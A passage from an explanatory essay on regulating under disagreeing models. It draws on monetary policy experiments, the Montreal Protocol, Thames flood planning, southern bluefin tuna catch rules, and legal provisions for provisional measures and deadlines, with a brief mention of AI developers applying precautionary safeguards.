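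A government might try to learn faster by choosing a policy partly for the evidence it would produce. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, tested this idea with a simulated central bank and two of the models from the earlier study of American inflation, the Samuelson-Solow model and the Lucas model. Predictable inflation lowers unemployment only in the Samuelson-Solow model. The two models fitted American data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well but implied very different policies.

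The researchers compared a bank that adjusts inflation partly to test the models with one that updates its beliefs but never experiments. Experiments shortened the median time to discover the right model by about 10 per cent, but the overall benefit was small. Learning was still slow. Starting from even odds and normal unemployment, the experimenting bank took a median of about 10 years to become 99 per cent sure of the Samuelson-Solow model when it was right, and about 22 years to become as sure of the Lucas model when that was right. The other bank took about 11 and 23 years.

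Experiments added little because a bank that did not experiment still learned by accident. As long as it gave the Samuelson-Solow model some weight, it raised and lowered inflation in response to unemployment, which tested both models. Random shocks to the economy also tested them. Experiments helped more when the bank already leaned towards the Lucas model, because such a bank otherwise kept inflation steady and so produced little evidence. They also helped more when the bank cared as much about inflation as about unemployment.

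The simulation makes learning easier than it would be for most regulators. The bank considers only two models, knows every number in both, and in these tests one of them is right. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that if a real bank's doubts are broader and vaguer, they have substantially understated the difficulty of its problem. A regulator may also lack the bank's accidental tests, since data from today's exposures may not distinguish the models, and raising exposure to learn more would be dangerous. The study is therefore a reason to expect little from experiments where ordinary policy already produces informative data, but it is weak evidence about hazards where ordinary policy doesn't produce such data.

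### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 is the best-known treaty that worked in steps. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

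Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls the uncertainty he faced as chief American negotiator. The models' predictions varied, and sometimes contradicted each other, each time scientists refined the models. They forecast no global ozone loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels, and thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. British scientists had reported a seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers regarded it as an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

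In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the government scientist Daniel Albritton gives a more favourable account of the models. He writes that scientists told the negotiators the world would lose about 10 per cent of its ozone in less than 75 years if emissions grew by 3 per cent a year. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss to about 2 per cent at most. Even then, the models forecast losses of 4 per cent at 40 degrees north and up to 7 per cent at 60 degrees north, which was a reason to cut emissions rather than only freeze them. He says the dispute was mainly about the measurements. Some scientists trusted the satellite and ground records that showed losses at high altitude, while others suspected that volcanic dust and drifting sensors had distorted the readings.

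The two accounts are compatible, but Albritton's makes Montreal a less extreme case of acting despite disagreement. The forecasts differed in size and timing, but all those he reports supported controlling emissions. In the regulator's example, by contrast, each model implies a different policy.

Countries agreed on a modest first step, with dates for further ones. They would freeze CFCs at 1986 levels in 1990, then cut them to 80 per cent of those levels in 1994 and to 50 per cent in 1999. A scientific review in 1989 would prepare for a meeting in 1990 to reconsider the limits. Most of the chlorine compounds last about a century in the atmosphere, so a limited cut made immediately would achieve more in the long run than a drastic cut later.

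The evidence came sooner than planned. About two weeks after the signing, an Antarctic expedition announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss on record. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and much of Asia between 1969 and 1986. The models behind the treaty had not predicted the Antarctic losses or the extent of the losses elsewhere. Governments later expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90. According to *The Antarctic ozone hole* in Physics Today, they moved from limiting CFC production to eliminating it.

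The first step also made the later ones cheaper. Benedick says the treaty convinced companies that the market for CFCs would shrink, so they raced to develop substitutes, and the costs turned out much lower than forecast. He was defending a treaty he had negotiated, but the speed of the later cuts supports his account. A regulator can't count on this in every industry, because it depends on whether substitutes can be found.

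NASA Earth Observatory describes a simulation of a world without the treaty, in which emissions keep growing by 3 per cent a year and 17 per cent of global ozone is gone by 2020. That figure is also a model's forecast, and some countries might have cut emissions even without a treaty.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Flood planners on the Thames have to prepare for sea level rise, but they can't predict how fast it will happen. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in London, closes to keep out dangerous tides. The first Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, arranged possible defences in a sequence called an adaptive pathway. Planners decide what they would build at each stage and monitor conditions to decide when to start each one.

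One threshold concerns the barrier's reliability. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, set a limit of 50 closures a year on average after engineers studied how much use would interfere with maintenance. Rising seas will bring more closures. Raising the defences upstream would let the agency allow higher tides up the river and close the barrier less often, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Longer-term options include improving the barrier, adding land to store floodwater, and building a new barrier, possibly with locks for ships.

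A threshold tells planners when the defences must be ready, so they have to decide earlier. If the sea is rising at a steady rate,

level at which to decide = level at which the new defence must work − rate of rise × lead time.

Suppose a new barrier must be working by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and it takes 30 years to approve and build. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, planners must decide by the time it has risen 16 centimetres. If it rises 12 millimetres a year, they must decide by 4 centimetres. Planners who consider both rates possible can make this decision without agreeing on the sea level in 2100, as long as they monitor the rate and allow for an increase in it.

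The agency's first full review shows how much such dates can move. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brings the deadline for upgrading the defences upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, and the choice of a long-term option forward from 2050 to 2040, to allow 30 years before the new system has to work in 2070. Downstream, the agency increased the planning time for upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The original plan had favoured two long-term options, but the agency kept all the options open because the economic advantage of those two had shrunk.

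Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including the cost of securing land for future defences. The estimate has risen by around half since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because existing defences are deteriorating faster than expected.

The plan suits a hazard that changes slowly and can be measured. A sudden acceleration in polar ice loss could leave less than 30 years for construction, which would be too little time however closely the agency monitored the hazard. The plan's hardest test will be the decision on the barrier, which will require a government to commit billions of pounds decades before the new system has to work. So far the agency has only revised dates and prepared options. Analysts could use robust decision-making to look for combinations of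 sea-level rise and lead time in which the sequence fails.

### Late, noisy and ignored signals

A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that sets off a specified action. Its usefulness depends on how reliable the signal is. Suppose the regulator in the example starts with M and switches to S when a test indicates that model C is right. The test detects C with probability 0.8 if C is right and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 if it isn't. If switching always makes the loss 15 higher than taking S from the start would, a mistaken switch leads to a loss of 65 under model A or 70 under model B. The average loss is then 46.2, compared with 41.7 with a perfect test and 50 from keeping M whatever happens.

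If the false-alarm rate exceeds about 24 per cent, the regulator would do better to ignore the test. Late detection also reduces the trigger's value. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the trigger is no longer worth having if late detection raises the loss after a switch under model C from 75 to more than about 89.

A warning signal can come late, as the ozone layer shows. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed. A trigger based on ozone loss would have gone off only after chlorine had crossed the threshold, when long-lived CFCs were already in the air. Measuring chlorine would have provided an earlier warning, although nobody then knew where the threshold lay. Where possible, a regulator should base a trigger on an early stage of the process that leads to harm,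 and set it well below the level that seems dangerous.

Ozone is also a noisy signal. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Scientists attribute much of the difference to unusual winds and still expect recovery by the 2070s. A rule that adjusted controls after each year's result would have relaxed them after 2025 and tightened them after 2026. Averaging over several years reduces false alarms but also delays real warnings.

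People can miss a clear signal because it contradicts their models. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites failed to report the ozone hole because their computers rejected readings far below the range that existing models predicted. The British team had hesitated to publish its own measurements because they seemed too fantastic. If a trigger for action depends on data filtered by a model, the filter can remove the very readings that should set it off. It would be safer for someone to examine the rejected readings, especially when they all differ from the predictions in the same direction.

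Governments can also stop paying for the measurements. Benedick says that in 1985 the British government, which opposed strong controls on CFCs, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, and an American chemical industry association paid instead. More recently, World Meteorological Organization figures in Refresher's *Ozónová vrstva sa hojí. Európu napriek tomu sužujú vysoké dávky ÚV žiarenia* show that the number of ozone monitoring stations has fallen from 130 to 110. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the organization's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. With fewer stations, a lack of reported problems is weaker evidence that there are none.

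Even a timely and accurate signal may not lead to action if officials can argue again about what to do when it arrives. Some fisheries avoid this by agreeing in advance how far to cut catches when fish stocks fall. The Thames plan's fixed dates are a partial safeguard, because the agency must reassess the long-term options by 2030 and choose one by 2040 even if no measurement has been alarming.

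## Designing rules and institutions before the models disagree

Governments that share a fishery have a reason to disagree about how many fish it contains, because a larger stock can justify a larger quota. Some now agree on a rule for calculating the catch limit from survey results, without first settling how many fish there are. They can agree on the rule while still believing different models of the stock.

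### Testing catch rules on rival models

Fisheries scientists test such rules using management strategy evaluation. They build several models of the stock that differ on the disputed points, such as how fast the fish breed. They also write candidate rules, each a formula for calculating a catch limit from monitoring data. Then they run every rule on every model for several simulated decades. In each simulated year, the program generates survey results with realistic errors, calculates the limit from them and removes that catch from the stock. The governments compare the results, choose a rule and apply it to real monitoring data.

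Suppose two countries share a stock of 100,000 tonnes. One believes the stock grows by 20 per cent a year before fishing, and the other believes it grows by 5 per cent. They could fix the catch at 10,000 tonnes a year. Or they could start at 10,000 tonnes, raise the catch by 10 per cent after any year in which the stock grew, and cut it by 20 per cent after any year in which it shrank. The table gives results after ten years, in thousands of tonnes.

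| Rule | Stock, if growth is 20% | Total catch, if growth is 20% | Stock, if growth is 5% | Total catch, if growth is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch | 360 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Adjustable catch | 259 | 159 | 91 | 55 |

The optimistic country can accept the adjustable rule because its model forecasts a much larger total catch and a stock that still more than doubles. The pessimistic country can accept it because, under its model, the fixed catch would destroy nearly two-thirds of the stock. Neither has to adopt the other's model. The example leaves out survey errors and any natural limit on the stock, but it shows why a rule that responds to data can be robust when no fixed catch is.

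The two countries still have to agree on a rule, so the unanimity problem remains. But they negotiate before either side knows what limit the rule will produce in ten years, which makes it harder to bargain for a particular number.

### Southern bluefin tuna

The best-known example is the management of southern bluefin tuna. Annual catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes in the early 1960s, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025). Australia, Japan and New Zealand set voluntary quotas in 1985 and formalised the arrangement in a convention that took effect in 1994, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna*. The convention created the commission of that name (CCSBT), whose members must vote unanimously to set a catch limit.

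By the late 1990s, Japan, Australia and New Zealand could not agree on how much to catch. Japan thought the stock was recovering and wanted to catch more, while the other two were much less hopeful. In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme, which it defended as a way to reduce the uncertainty, and Australia and New Zealand took it to court. The CCSBT attributes the breakdown to great uncertainty about the stock, conflicting views on how to resolve it, rival methods of assessment and the lack of an agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit.

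The commission's scientists dealt with the uncertainty by agreeing on a set of models that covered the plausible range for the stock and the fishery. Between 2002 and 2011 they used simulations to test many candidate rules, and the members adopted one, the Bali Procedure. It came late, as the spawning stock had already fallen to between 3 and 7 per cent of its original size, according to an estimate cited in CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011). The members aimed to rebuild it to 20 per cent by 2035.

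A second rule, the Cape Town Procedure, has guided catch limits since 2021. Scientists calculate the limit from only three sets of data: the catch rate of fishing boats, an estimate of the number of two-year-old fish and an estimate of the spawning stock. They estimate the number of young fish by genetic tagging, which means taking tissue from live fish, releasing them and looking for the same DNA in later catches. If they tagged 5,000 fish and found 25 of them among 10,000 caught later, they would estimate a population of 5,000 × 10,000/25, or 2 million. They also use DNA to estimate the spawning stock, by counting how often sampled fish are close relatives.

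The CCSBT tuned the formula to give a 50 per cent chance of rebuilding the stock to 30 per cent of its original level by 2035, and a 70 per cent chance of reaching the older target of 20 per cent. Each limit lasts three years. A change must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes. The maximum protects fishing companies from sudden cuts but also slows the response to a collapse.

Every three years, scientists use the full set of models to estimate how far the stock has recovered, but they don't use this stock assessment to recommend the limit. Commission members can therefore argue about the latest assessment without delaying the next quota.

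The stock has recovered faster than planned. The commission estimates that it was at about 5 per cent of its original spawning level in 2010 and 20 per cent in 2020. According to the commission's summary of the 2026 assessment, it is now at 28 per cent, with a range of 21 to 37, up from 23 per cent in 2023. The current estimate is about the level that would support the largest sustainable catch. The commission now projects that the stock will meet the 30 per cent target by 2028 instead of 2035.

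This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The members had already cut catches before they adopted the rule, and nobody can observe how the stock would have fared if they had gone on bargaining. The early and late percentages are also not strictly comparable, because since 2017 the scientists have reported total reproductive output, which weights fish of each age by their contribution to breeding, as CCSBT's *Chairman’s report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) explains. The range is hard to interpret because the commission's summary calls it a 95 per cent interval in one place and the 10th to 90th percentiles in another. The institutional achievement is more secure, since governments that once could not set a limit have now used two successive rules to set limits through to 2029.

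The rule sets the total catch but not how the members share it. Mongabay reports that Indonesia sought a larger share in 2025 and fell short. The members did agree on shares for 2027 to 2029, probably more easily than the Colorado River states can, because the total catch was growing while the river's supply is shrinking.

### When the data leave the tested range

A rule that scientists have tested on a set of models may still fail if all of those models leave out something important. In the two-country example, suppose a disease that neither country's model included makes the stock shrink by 10 per cent a year even without fishing. The adjustable rule cuts the catch every year, but the stock still falls to about 11,000 tonnes after ten years. If the countries had stopped fishing at once, 35,000 tonnes would have remained.

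The tuna commission prepares for such cases with what it calls metarules. *Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations* defines exceptional circumstances as events or observations outside the range for which the scientists tested the procedure. Examples are a count of young fish or a catch rate that none of the models would produce, and new knowledge that would change the models. The scientists check for these every year and, if they find any, judge whether the consequences are severe enough to revise the advice.

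They had to do this in 2026, after the 2025 catch rate turned out to be unusually high. They declared exceptional circumstances but judged the risk to the stock to be low because the trend was upward. They therefore kept their recommended limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, which already included the maximum increase of 3,000 tonnes.

That seems sensible, though a high catch rate doesn't always mean that fish are plentiful. In the 1980s, trawlers off Newfoundland kept up their catch rates by following the remaining cod as they gathered in fewer places, which helped to hide the collapse of the stock. The tuna scientists can check the boats' records against two sources of genetic evidence, so they are less likely to misjudge the stock because of one misleading series.

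An escape clause can also bring back the bargaining that the rule was meant to end, because any member who dislikes a limit can look for an exceptional circumstance. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* tries to prevent this by stating that the process is not for "tinkering" with the limit. It also says that nobody can list every exceptional circumstance in advance, so some judgement is still needed. The Bali Procedure ended for a more ordinary reason. It depended on counting young tuna from aircraft, and when those surveys stopped, the scientists had to develop a new procedure.

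### Deadlock and deadlines

If the law does not say what happens when a vote fails, the status quo continues. The law in the tuna dispute had no such provision, so judges supplied one. In August 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said it could not settle the scientific disagreement, but it ordered the three countries to keep to the limits they had last agreed and to stop experimental fishing unless the other two consented. A year later another tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

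Falling back on the last agreed limit stops each side from catching as much as it likes while the talks continue, but it would not protect a stock that was collapsing under that limit. Negotiators could choose a harsher default, such as a limit that falls by 10 per cent for every year without agreement. This would give a country that wanted to fish more a strong reason to settle. But any default benefits countries that prefer it to the likely compromise, so a country that wanted deep cuts would gain by refusing.

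Another solution is to name someone who decides. In the European Union, approval of a pesticide expires on a fixed date unless the authorities renew it. In 2023 the member states voted twice on the weedkiller glyphosate without reaching the required majority for or against. The decision then fell to the European Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years. This arrangement keeps the procedure from continuing indefinitely, but it also lets governments abstain on an unpopular question and blame the Commission for the decision.

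Nobody can impose a decision where compliance is voluntary, as in most climate negotiations. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*, propose a mediated procedure for such groups. Each member's opinion is a point x_i, and d(z, x_i) measures how far a proposal z is from it. The moderator proposes the z that minimises

sum of w_i × d(z, x_i)² over all members i,

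where w_i is the weight of member i. The members then adjust their positions in the light of each other's, the moderator makes a new proposal, and this continues until they agree. If three equally weighted governments think a measure is worth 10, 20 and 60, the first proposal is the average, 30. The method also works for opinions that are whole probability distributions, for which a simple average may make no sense.

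The procedure assumes that members want an agreement enough to move towards one. It could help governments that honestly disagree about a forecast, but not a government that benefits from delay. A group that may not reach agreement still needs a default.

A deadline stops officials from commissioning one study after another, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an American company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical, and the agency had 90 days to review it. If the agency took no action, the company could start production, even if the agency's scientists still disagreed about the chemical. In 2016 Congress changed this by requiring the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before a company can make it. The same deadline now puts pressure on the company to supply data, but harmless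 products are delayed when the agency falls behind.

People also make worse decisions in a hurry. Since 1992 the United States Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for reviewing new medicines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines approved in the two months before the deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Economists and officials at the agency disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A regulator can reduce this danger by making the decision due at the deadline provisional.

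### How much support each measure needs

Slaughtering a herd by mistake does much more harm than adding monitoring by mistake, so a regulator can require more models to predict danger before ordering slaughter. The next table uses the five independent models from the comparison of alarm thresholds, with the same error rates and a 10 per cent initial chance of danger. For each measure, it assumes an invented ratio between the harm of omitting it when the danger is real and the harm of taking it when there is none.

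| Measure | Wrongly omitting it, relative to wrongly taking it | Probability of danger needed | Alarms needed out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% | 1 |
| Temporary restriction | 50 times as bad | 2% | 2 |
| Lasting restriction | 5 times as bad | 17% | 3 |
| Irreversible measure with heavy losses | one-tenth as bad | 91% | 4 |

On these figures, one alarming model is enough to start monitoring, and a second is enough for a temporary restriction. Disagreement then affects how strong the response is but doesn't prevent one. A more severe hazard lowers the number of alarms needed, and a measure that is harder to undo raises it.

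Many nuclear reactors have a graded system of this kind. Four separate channels measure a quantity such as pressure. If one channel's reading passes the limit, operators get an alarm, and if two do, the reactor shuts down automatically. A single faulty sensor therefore can't cause or prevent a shutdown by itself. Engineers worry about faults that affect all four channels at once, such as an error in shared software, and regulators should worry about models derived from the same earlier model for the same reason.

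Graded thresholds lead to a different dispute, over which row of the table a measure belongs in. A company will say a temporary ban would ruin it for good, and a campaign group will say the harm is irreversible. Officials can limit such disputes by classifying measures before a case arises, though the classification may still be wrong for a hazard nobody anticipated.

Developers of advanced AI face the same choice with much less evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to forecast harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The participants expected the field to need several models rather than one. The report suggests that the same safeguard may be best even under models with very different damage estimates, but it leaves open how to combine results that diverge. Some developers have acted without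 a settled forecast. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but was applying stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (2025) describes a similar precaution for biological and chemical risks, taken without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies effectively required evidence of safety before leaving the safeguards off. Each company also judged its own evidence, whereas workshop participants wanted independent evaluators to be able to challenge a developer's risk models.

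### Who admits and removes models

Any rule that refers to "the plausible models" gives power to whoever draws up the list of models that count as plausible. If anyone can add a model at any time, an opponent of action can reopen a decision just before it is due. If the list is closed, officials may go on using models that new evidence has undermined.

Florida has dealt with this problem since 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. Insurers wanted to base their prices on simulations of future storms, and consumers suspected that insurers would choose whichever simulation justified the highest price. The state created a commission of specialists, including statisticians, engineers and actuaries, to decide which models insurers may use. The commission publishes its standards before it examines each model against them. It revises the standards regularly, so developers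 must resubmit their models.

The arrangement stops both sides from introducing a convenient model halfway through an argument over prices. It also favours models that resemble the ones the specialists already understand. If the standards rely heavily on the historical record of storms, they could keep out a correct forecast that future storms will differ from past ones.

The tuna commission handles this by separating ordinary revision from emergencies. Its scientists have changed their set of models as new kinds of data became available, including aerial surveys in 2009, close-kin genetics in 2013 and genetic tagging in 2019. But a new model does not automatically change the catch formula. Members review the procedure every six years, next in 2027, and may depart from it between reviews only in exceptional circumstances. A regulator could adopt a similar calendar, with a closing date for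 new models before each decision and an exception for evidence of serious and imminent harm. It should also give written reasons for removing a model, since otherwise officials could drop one because its forecast was inconvenient.

### Publishing dissent and low-confidence results

Expert bodies can also get stuck on the wording of their advice. The tuna commission (CCSBT) separates two tasks for its scientific committee that other bodies often combine. Under its terms of reference, the committee reports consensus, majority and minority views about the state of the stock, but makes recommendations by consensus. A scientist who disagrees about the state of the stock can therefore put that on record without blocking the report. The committee could still fail to agree on a recommendation, and an agreed formula helps in that case.

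The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee votes directly on interest rates, so its members never have to agree on a forecast. The nine members meet eight times a year, often with different views of how the economy works. A simple majority decides, and the Governor has a casting vote if there is a tie. The Bank publishes how each member voted, so outsiders can see how close the decision was.

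Publishing a minority view makes it less likely that a serious warning will be left out of an agreed text, as the fastest ice loss was left out of the main range of sea-level projections in 2007. But people who want to delay action may quote the dissent as proof that the science is unsettled. Others can also repeat a low-confidence figure without its label, so that readers mistake a possibility scientists could not exclude for a prediction. Publication is therefore safer where no rule requires consensus. It also helps if the experts explain which assumption they disagree about and what evidence would settle it.

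### Provisional measures with a review date

Lawmakers can make early action easier to accept by making it temporary. Under Article 7 of the European Union's general food law of 2002, authorities may take provisional measures if an assessment identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

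Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, is similar. It lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that it seeks the missing evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable period. In a 2003 case about Japanese restrictions on American apples, the organization's Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow a proper assessment of the risk, and that uncertainty alone is not enough. A government with three detailed models that disagree might therefore be unable to rely on Article 5.7.

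It could still have another defence. In a 1998 dispute over beef from cattle treated with hormones, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may base a measure on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. The European Community nevertheless lost, because the studies it relied on did not address the specific risk from hormone residues in meat. Under world trade law, a government can therefore act before scientists agree, but it needs evidence about the danger in question.

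Provisional measures let officials act before they have a final answer, but they tend to outlast the reasons for them. Japan required exporting countries to prove that a quarantine treatment worked on each variety of several fruits, in case a treatment that killed pests on one variety failed on another. Japan defended this requirement as provisional, but the WTO Appellate Body found in 1999 that Japan had neither looked for the evidence needed to settle the question nor reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time.

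Reviews can also run late when officials intend to hold them. In 2013 the European Union restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the risk to bees and said that it would begin a review within two years. The European Food Safety Authority published its new assessment in February 2018, confirming most of the concerns, and the Union banned all outdoor use later that year. The delay kept in place a restriction that the new evidence supported. If the assessment had cleared the insecticides, farmers would have been restricted for longer than necessary.

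The default determines what happens if the models still disagree at the review. In the example with three options and three models, suppose the regulator takes the moderate measure for five years. If the measure lapses unless all the models support it, the regulator goes back to doing nothing. If it continues unless all the models support repeal, it could last indefinitely. A review date without a stated default therefore only postpones the argument. A better provision would name the study the regulator must complete, who pays for it and which rule applies if the study doesn't resolve the disagreement. The party that benefits from the default should not be the only one able to produce the evidence.

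### Writing the choices into law

Few lawyers know the methods that analysts use to find robust options. Stanley (2025), in *Astrolabes for the Anthropocene*, tries to connect law with these methods through four principles: rationality, relevance and reasonableness, which are familiar in law, and robustness, which comes from engineering.

Stanley uses "rationality" to mean assembling the information in an orderly way, as users of robust decision-making do when they list their options, uncertainties and standard of success. Officials have to judge relevance twice, first to put everything relevant into the lists and later to identify which results matter to the decision. He suggests that they identify those results by asking where a policy passes or fails a critical threshold, such as a minimum standard of flood protection.

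Stanley does not think the law should impose a universal measure of robustness. He thinks minimum standards may suit critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, but that measures based on regret fit better elsewhere. He compares these measures to the way courts weigh a restriction of constitutional rights against its purpose. Finally, reasonableness governs how officials justify the choice. He proposes that they write down which pass-or-fail thresholds and which measure of robustness they used, or, in other words, which goals they put first.

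In the example with three options and three models, the written record would require an official who chose the strict measure to state that losses above 60 were unacceptable. An official who chose the moderate measure might state that the aim was to limit regret to 40. Critics could then dispute the standard instead of guessing at it. But Stanley would have officials record these choices in the legal instrument that contains the decision. By then they have seen the results and, as with the loss ceiling, can pick whichever standard supports the option they prefer. He notes that analysts often try several measures of robustness with the people involved. Officials could do this on invented or past cases, then fix the standard before they run the models on the new case.

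His proposal is a theoretical framework, and he leaves detailed case studies to others. He expects resistance from judges, some of whom have dismissed speculation about hypothetical events as crystal-ball gazing or divination. Ordinary standards of proof are little help, because nobody can show that a modelled future is more likely than not when experts dispute the probabilities. He suggests that a court could instead ask whether the officials took appropriate precautions without sacrificing too much else, and whether they were open about the limits of the analysis.

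Rules fixed in advance also raise a legal problem, which Stanley mentions only briefly. A law that triggers a measure automatically may prevent officials from using their own judgement when they are supposed to, or bind a later parliament. The tuna commission avoids this because its formula produces only a recommendation, and the members still vote on the limit. Since they can reject it, the arrangement also depends on their continuing to think that the rule serves them better than a return to bargaining.
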